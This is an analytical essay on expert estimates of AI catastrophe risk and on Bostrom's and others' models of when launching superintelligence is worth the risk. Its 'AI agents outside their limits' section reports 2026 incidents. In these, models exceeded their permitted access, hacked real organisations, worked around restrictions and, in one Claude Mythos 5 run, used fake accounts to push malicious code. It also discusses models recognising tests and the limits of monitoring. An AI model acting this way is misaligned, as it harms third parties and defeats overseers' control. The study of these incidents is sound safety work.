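| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Four or more of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040, if progress is rapid | about 25% |

Wording made a large difference in the 2023 survey. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified losing control of AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%, although a time limit can only lower the true probability. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the figures are too rough for fine comparisons. The means, between 14% and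 19%, were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

All three versions of the survey question combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone could give the same answer as one who expects it to rule over a comfortable human population, so the survey can't help settle whether an AI that took over would spare people, as Christiano thinks it might. Someone who fears a dictator with an AI army may not know how to answer, because the dictator would disempower nearly everyone but not the human species.

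The panel's question avoids that ambiguity but leaves out a bloodless takeover. It counts a catastrophe only if AI directly causes it and more than a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today, dies within five years. An AI-caused pandemic on that scale would count even if humanity later recovered. Because the questions differ, the panel's 10% is not an update of the 5% from 2023.

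The panel's answers also depend heavily on the speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and about two thirds in the rapid one. To combine these answers into a single probability, one must also estimate how likely each scenario is. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the institute asked panel members to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress without letting them reject all three.

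Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

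The newer panel may have made the same mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these famous mathematics problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

This record is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight. But accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the record doesn't show whose view of catastrophe is right.

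Survey results also depend on who responds. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is normal for a large survey of experts but may introduce bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such a bias can be. Before an event at Harvard University, attendees' median answer to a close variant of the first question in the table was about 50%.

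Individual estimates cover almost the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Geoffrey Irving gave a figure of about 50% in TIME in October 2026.

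These figures are personal judgements. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. This is consistent with the estimate, which is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

### What separates believers from doubters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project from April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the two groups' medians are not estimates of what experts in general believe.

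The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, that meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. AI rule over a large and prosperous population would not count.

Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

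Any estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends partly on how the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. An estimate that is low because it assumes such laws will pass is a poor reason not to pass them.

The groups agreed on more than one might expect from their medians. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also forecast the chance of any of a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

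Timing accounts for much of the disagreement, though the broader set of outcomes also includes some far milder than extinction. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they thought killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned participants started from the fact that many animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Both groups also looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe if each event happens and if it does not.

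| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
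| Technology that could cause human extinction comes closer | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Learning the outcome of the first event would do the most to bring the two groups' views together. The event depends on tests like those of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Even so, learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap on average, reducing a typical difference of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

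Part of the reason is that someone who puts the probability at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The sceptics could still change their minds a great deal, but only if something they considered very unlikely happened.

The last row suggests that the mathematical results of 2026 would have changed neither group's estimates much. Both groups also expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe from faster economic growth before 2030. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger, and the concerned group cared more about whether alignment was going well.

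A commenter on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. This is a reasonable worry about many-step arguments like MIRI's. But superforecasters' records are mostly in other subjects, and in the 2022 tournament they predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

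Field's survey of 111 people who work on or study machine learning found a similar division. One cluster of respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other cluster saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

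The least worried people knew the least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Unfamiliarity with the research may explain some of the doubt, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme, so the sample is too narrow to show how common each view is.

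### AI agents outside their limits

Sceptics in 2023 asked for real demonstrations, and there were some in 2026. Agents got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies, and in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9) described further unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most of those cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

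The most troubling published case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one instance in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

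These cases support one part of the argument that AI could take over. A system that persistently pursues a task may try to get around restrictions, and it may deceive people if that helps. These models behaved this way without being given a hostile goal.

The cases are much weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own, because each model was apparently trying to finish a task that people had set. Stronger evidence of a lasting, independent goal would be, for example, a model that pursued the same unassigned aim in many unrelated tasks, even when this meant failing at its assigned work, and hid what it was doing.

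A model's beliefs about its target also matter. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target has made a different mistake from one that knowingly attacks a hospital. The first mistake still harms the victims, and a more capable system could do great damage by making it.

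The published counts also don't measure how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use. The 9 runs out of 43 come from one hacking exercise without safeguards. After an earlier search missed an incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about crude misbehaviour but less so about subtle misbehaviour, because any flaw shared by all Claude models might also affect the reviewer.

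How much an incident should change someone's view depends on how well each theory predicted it. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if training tends to produce dangerous goals as it is otherwise. Someone who gave this tendency a 10% chance should then raise their estimate to about 18%, while someone who gave it 0.1% should raise theirs to about 0.2%. If mere over-eagerness predicts the incident equally well, neither estimate should change. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same incident report and still disagree widely.

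Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models can tell when they are being tested. If the models can tell, better results would be weak evidence of how they act when they think the stakes are real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations.

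*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" (blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they do, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

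METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

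If the risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it will stay low only while those limits last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's findings are therefore compatible with Hubinger's 10% and give little support for expecting the risk to stay low.

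### Evidence for the other outcomes

It is well documented that some people want to seize power, whereas it is uncertain whether an AI system would. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, and about half succeeded. Past plotters had to win over soldiers and officials, however, so the historical rate cannot show how often coups would succeed if machines replaced those people.

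Surveys give only indirect evidence of how likely researchers think each outcome is. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% of the researchers who rated a list of scenarios thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. A scenario can seem concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the survey could not separate these two reasons.

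The panel did give a probability for democratic decline. It put a 25% chance on two more of the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040, in addition to China and Russia, which already count as authoritarian. This figure can't serve as a probability of power concentration, because it includes regimes that didn't gain power through AI or didn't last long, and it might miss a company that quietly controlled an elected government.

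Company assessments have a similar gap. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as the dangers that Anthropic's August report covers. One part of the report concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which bears on the fear that an insider could give a model secret loyalties. It does not cover a government that openly orders an obedient system to help it stay in power.

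The closest forecast for gradual disempowerment comes from the 2023 collaboration, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people now have over other species. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, so the typical sceptic also expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually. The question covers every route to that outcome, including a sudden takeover and a willing handover, and some participants would not have considered the outcome bad. Studies of chatbot users and of workers' share of income measure possible early steps, but nobody knows how often such steps lead to a permanent loss of influence.

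There is even less evidence that superintelligence might never arrive. Both groups in the collaboration gave a 10% to 12% chance of a world without very powerful AI by 2100. That figure includes technical failure, a ban and civilisation collapsing first, and in many of those worlds such AI could still arrive after 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that beats leading professionals in every mainly non-physical job. That date assumes such AI comes this century, so it leaves out the worlds Bostrom worries about.

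Earlier moratoria are not a sound basis for estimating the probability of a permanent worldwide ban. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Governments can evidently act quickly, but limiting who may use a model is a much smaller step than ending development. OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days, though a company that stops voluntarily while its competitors continue has a strong incentive to restart.

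Estimates of how good the future would be if humanity survives have the weakest evidence of all. MacAskill's estimate that it would achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value is one philosopher's judgement, and surveys do not test it. In a 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good long-run outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. That is consistent with MacAskill's estimate, because a future that achieved a tenth of its possible value could still count as good.

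Because present harms are already happening, forecasts mostly concern their scale. The median expert on the panel expected a major harm event by 2050, most likely from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from ordinary technology, but it is also compatible with every other outcome, since a world heading for a takeover would probably have such events too.

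These estimates cannot be used to rank the outcomes by likelihood. Extinction has the most estimates because researchers have asked about it most, and the lack of an estimate for power concentration is not evidence that power concentration is unlikely.

### Observations that should move the estimates

The estimated probability of AI takeover should rise if evaluators find models pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks when nobody gave them that goal, particularly if the models hide it. It should also rise if a model passes METR's test by copying itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Another year without such evidence from weak models should lower it only slightly. Good behaviour from much stronger models would lower it more, if researchers could show that the models did not know they were being tested.

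Controlled trials would be more informative than surveys about the likelihood of people using AI to cause mass destruction. Researchers could measure whether novices with AI help can complete the harder steps of dangerous laboratory work, using harmless substitutes. If the novices succeeded, that would be a strong warning that the risk is high. If health agencies quickly detected and contained a simulated outbreak in exercises, that would suggest the risk is lower.

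A coup becomes more likely as armies and police forces buy systems that carry out a leader's orders without relying on people who could refuse. Finding a secret loyalty in a model already in use should raise the estimate more, because it would show that someone had tried to plant one and that earlier checks had failed. The estimate should fall if several independent bodies must approve changes to such systems and have blocked an improper one.

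Gradual disempowerment is easier to detect by checking whether institutions can take work back from AI than by looking at averages. If public agencies and companies regularly do so when AI serves people badly, human influence is holding up. If they want to but no longer have the staff, money or legal power, the estimated likelihood of gradual disempowerment should rise, even while the economy grows.

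A permanent halt would look more likely if governments added new conditions for ending a temporary ban after the original ones were met. A long fall in AI investment would also make it look more likely, especially if the fall continued while computing got cheaper. A restriction that covered several countries and ended on schedule would be good evidence against a permanent halt, and much better evidence than one company's pause.

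MacAskill's pessimism about the future if humanity survives is hard to test, but researchers could start with his doubt that reflection leads people to similar moral views. They could give people who disagree morally good AI advisers and plenty of time, then see whether their plans for the far future become more alike. The agreement would have to hold up with different advisers, because people who all used the same model might agree only because it persuaded them.

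## How much risk would justify avoiding delay

Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile depends mostly on whose lives count. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease at once, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.8% of everyone now alive. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, lowering it by one part in a billion could be enough.

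### When future generations count

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years to use them, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of that time. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of the future, which makes up for the delay. If humanity has more than a billion years, the same reduction in risk makes up for an even longer delay. By the same arithmetic, waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in ten million.

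On this view, a delay loses little because nearly all of the future still lies ahead when the delay ends. Never building superintelligence would lose most of the future's potential value, and so be almost as bad as extinction, unless a society without it could achieve much of that value.

Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and a pause would cut this to 10% but might become permanent. If permanent stagnation is worth nothing, the pause is better as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below 11%, since 0.89 × 0.9 is about 0.8, the chance of surviving a launch now. If stagnation is worth half as much as success, the limit rises to 25%. The length of the pause hardly affects either figure. Barnett's worry that human values would change during a very long delay is a good reason to distrust the ten-million-year figure, but a weak objection to a delay of a few decades.

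### A choice between now and never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

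His simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The highest tolerable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

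The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy. Someone who took that gamble would have a 97% chance of dying immediately and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years, which averages out to 42 years. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, waiting until the launch is safer.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom's second model lets people choose the launch date. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before it arrives. The best time to wait, in years, is

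*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The annual death rate before the launch is *m*<sub>0</sub>, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it falls to *m*<sub>1</sub>, or 1/1,400. The rate of safety progress, *g*, is the share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes. If *g* is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The formula uses the equivalent continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which is about 0.105 when *g* is 10%. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately.

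With *g* at 10% and an initial risk of 50%, the expression in square brackets is about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. An initial risk of 20% gives a wait of about eight months, and 5% gives no wait.

The formula comes from comparing the gains and losses of waiting slightly longer. If the current risk is *p*, waiting lowers it at the rate *rp*, and each person also gets a little more ordinary life. But people die at the rate *m*<sub>0</sub> and lose their 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. The gains and losses are equal when

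*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

With *g* at 10%, this level of risk is about 19%. Any delay under the rule ends when the risk falls to that level, whether it started at 20% or 99%. Because the rule is based on a level of risk instead of a date, people who repeated the calculation each year would keep getting the same launch date, provided safety improved as expected.

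| Safety progress per year (*g*) | Risk at which waiting ends | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress raises the model's limit on acceptable risk, because waiting achieves less. With no progress at all, the limit is 97%, as in the simpler model. In the model, a long wait is best only if the initial risk is very high, even if researchers have barely begun to solve alignment.

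People's estimates of the initial risk matter just as much. Someone who starts from the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and expects *g* to be 10% would launch at once. Someone who starts from MIRI's 90% would wait about 15 years.

The assumed death rate also biases the model towards an early launch. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year and will rise as today's population ages. With 0.8% in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%, and the best wait from an initial risk of 20% grows from eight months to several years. So even a strictly person-affecting calculation supports a longer wait than Bostrom's headline numbers suggest.

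### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, living for centuries counts for much less, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. With *g* at 10%, the risk at which waiting ends falls from 19% to 15%, and the best wait from an initial risk of 20% becomes 2.6 years.

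Expecting a better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If that life is twice as good as life now, with the same discount rate, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 25%. Even if it were infinitely good, it would be best to wait while the risk was above 34%, because waiting would improve people's odds of reaching that life by more than deaths during the wait would reduce them.

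Bostrom also allows for caution about gambling with one's life. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He uses a standard formula in which each extra year adds less value than the last, and takes the rate of decline from health economics. Combined with the discount and the doubled quality of life, this gives a wait of about one year if the initial risk is 20%, and 8.4 years if it is 50%. In both cases people would launch at a risk of around 20%.

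The evidence behind that rate of decline concerns lives of ordinary length, so it gives little guidance on whether a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth nearly as much as their fiftieth. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, living much beyond about 70 adds little, so the best launch date is considerably later. He rejects this view, arguing that people may think little of extra years only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it can't show how much anyone would value a lifespan of 1,400 years.

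### A short pause near the end

Bostrom splits the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards, because safety research may go faster once developers have the system they intend to launch. In his main scenarios, safety work in the first four months of the pause removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate falls to 25% for the next year, then to 5% or 10% for five years, and finally to 2%.

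If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause under the slower of these schedules would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 26%. Many of the model's results give the same figure because the assumed burst of rapid safety progress ends then. If the burst lasted longer, the best pause would generally be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety research is going unusually well, but it cannot show how long that will last.

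Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up development. Suppose AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to skip those five years, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists.

This plan assumes that an AGI is dangerous only after people launch it. But the models that escaped their test environments in 2026 did so before release, and a much more capable system might use a long period of study to find a way out. If keeping the system for study is itself risky, hurrying towards that stage is less attractive.

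Safety tests could help people decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's model, decision-makers do not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They test the system each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, and its chance of failing equals the current risk. A system with an 80% risk would fail four tests out of five on average, so a series of passes suggests that the risk is lower. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

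When testing is possible, the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep waiting after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15% to 17%, because good results let people launch sooner.

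All these benefits depend on dangerous systems being more likely to fail, which may not be true of systems that can recognise a test.

### Growth and background danger

Greater wealth is a weaker reason to risk extinction than longer life is. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should stop rapid AI progress. In his simplest model, a planner switches on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Growth stops when the planner switches the AI off, as Tom Houlden explains in his summary for non-economists (2024).

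In Jones's model, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of losing everything then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. Jones starts from a ratio of six, roughly the figure for the United States. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive.

The planner's choice depends heavily on how fast well-being rises with consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If the benefits of consumption level off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4%.

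In that second case, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better. Nobody should then accept a one-off extinction risk above 14% for wealth alone. If the same technology also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the limit would rise to 57%, with no discount for distant years. Extra consumption soon adds little value, but an extra year of life may keep most of its value, which explains most of the difference between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bolder ones.

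A 2021 model by the researcher Damon Binder considers only whether humanity survives and reaches its full potential, leaving out wealth and individual lifespans. Waiting is still risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease might wipe humanity out before it has an aligned superintelligence to protect it. If this background risk is *b* a year and safety progress cuts the risk from launching superintelligence by a fraction *r* each year, waiting should end when the launch risk falls to *b*/(*b* + *r*). With *b* at 0.1% and *r* at 10%, that is about 1%.

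Replacing *b* with *m*<sub>0</sub> and ignoring the tiny *m*<sub>1</sub> makes this formula identical to Bostrom's. The difference between launching at 19% and at 1% therefore comes entirely from what counts as a loss during the delay. Bostrom counts each person's death, at 2.5% a year, while Binder counts only human extinction, at 0.1%.

| Initial risk from launching | Best wait, counting each death (Bostrom) | Best wait, counting only extinction (Binder) |
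|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | about 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | about 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | about 38 years |

Both columns assume that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Binder's waits are much longer than Bostrom's but still far shorter than ten million years, because the background risk adds up. They would be shorter if other technologies made the world more dangerous in the meantime. If the background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so in this model humanity should always launch superintelligence at some point.

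Binder's formula also shows how sharing safety research could backfire. A government that fears destruction in a war faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If that background risk is 1% a year, the government would launch advanced AI once the risk from launching fell below about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% could prompt the government to launch when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. This is a reason to calm the rivalry between governments rather than keep safety techniques secret, because secrecy would leave any reckless launch more dangerous.

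### Consent and the lottery

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Overruling them because a formula shows they would gain is paternalism, and he rejects it when there is a 95% chance that everyone dies.

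In the LessWrong discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Likewise, one can study the consequences of launching without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a launch exposes everyone to the same danger, whereas a patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it.

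People who accepted the same probabilities would also disagree about when to launch. Those who are old, seriously ill or very poor have less to lose by gambling, and many of them can't wait for better odds the way a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch. A majority vote would be more legitimate than a decision by a company, but people on either side could die if they lost the vote.

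Another critic in that discussion compared the 97% gamble to a lottery in which a government kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Under the simple model, the lottery is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone, because life expectancy is the same. Most people would find the lottery monstrous. Yet the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the lottery's survivors could have descendants.

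Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he does not claim a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people on purpose may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both differences are real, but the comparison still has force at the risks where launching is optimal in his fuller models. Launching at 19% has the same expected death toll as choosing 1.5 billion people by lot and killing them. Someone who would refuse the lottery but accept the launch needs a reason other than life expectancy.

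### Future generations and other cures

Several critics thought it strange to leave out future generations. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any small chance of immortality. Bostrom said that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated judgement. Many people seem to care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, so it is reasonable to ask what follows from that concern alone.

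Even modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. A commenter considered the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, for which the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is 1,120 years. If people gave up 10% of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later, they would wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. In the model, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during the wait, but life expectancy for everyone alive today, including those who die waiting, would still be about 1,008 years.

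Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. If treatments for ageing cut the death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400, and people discounted the future at 1.5% a year, the best pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% risk would be almost 15 years. Even before a treatment existed, a longer wait for superintelligence could be justified if people were confident that one would arrive within five years.

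Bostrom admits that treatments for ageing could considerably change the best date to launch superintelligence, but a critic complained that he never estimates how likely they are. This is a serious gap, because AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up medical research. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow. He thinks there is a decent chance that today's methods for preserving the dead work, but hardly anyone uses them. If everyone did, and half could later be revived, the effective death rate in his model would halve, and it would be best to wait until the risk fell to 10% instead of 19%.

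Bostrom says that the paper supports no particular policy, because nobody fully controls the launch date and attempts to change it have side effects. Häggström thinks this disclaimer is a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and fears that politicians or company leaders will take the numbers literally. The disclaimer is accurate, since small changes to the assumptions move the best launch date by decades, which also means that the paper can't be cited as proof that a fast launch would save lives.

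### How quickly safety improves

Nobody has measured *g*, which is how much a year of safety work lowers the probability that a system would cause a catastrophe if launched. Researchers would need to know that probability before and after the year of work. In practice they measure how often models misbehave in tests, which is a different quantity.

Newer Claude models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5, but perhaps only because they could tell they were being tested. Even if the improvement were real, it would not show whether a year's work removes 1% or 50% of the risk of catastrophe. For a system with a 50% initial risk, Bostrom's formula recommends launching immediately in the first case and waiting almost four years in the second.

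Capabilities are easier to measure, and METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. In his formula, Bostrom assumes that safety work steadily lowers the risk of a launch. But if companies use a delay to build far more powerful systems, the risk could stay the same or rise. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment between 2025 and August 2026, despite a year of safety research. A delay is much more likely to help if capabilities stop growing while safety work continues.

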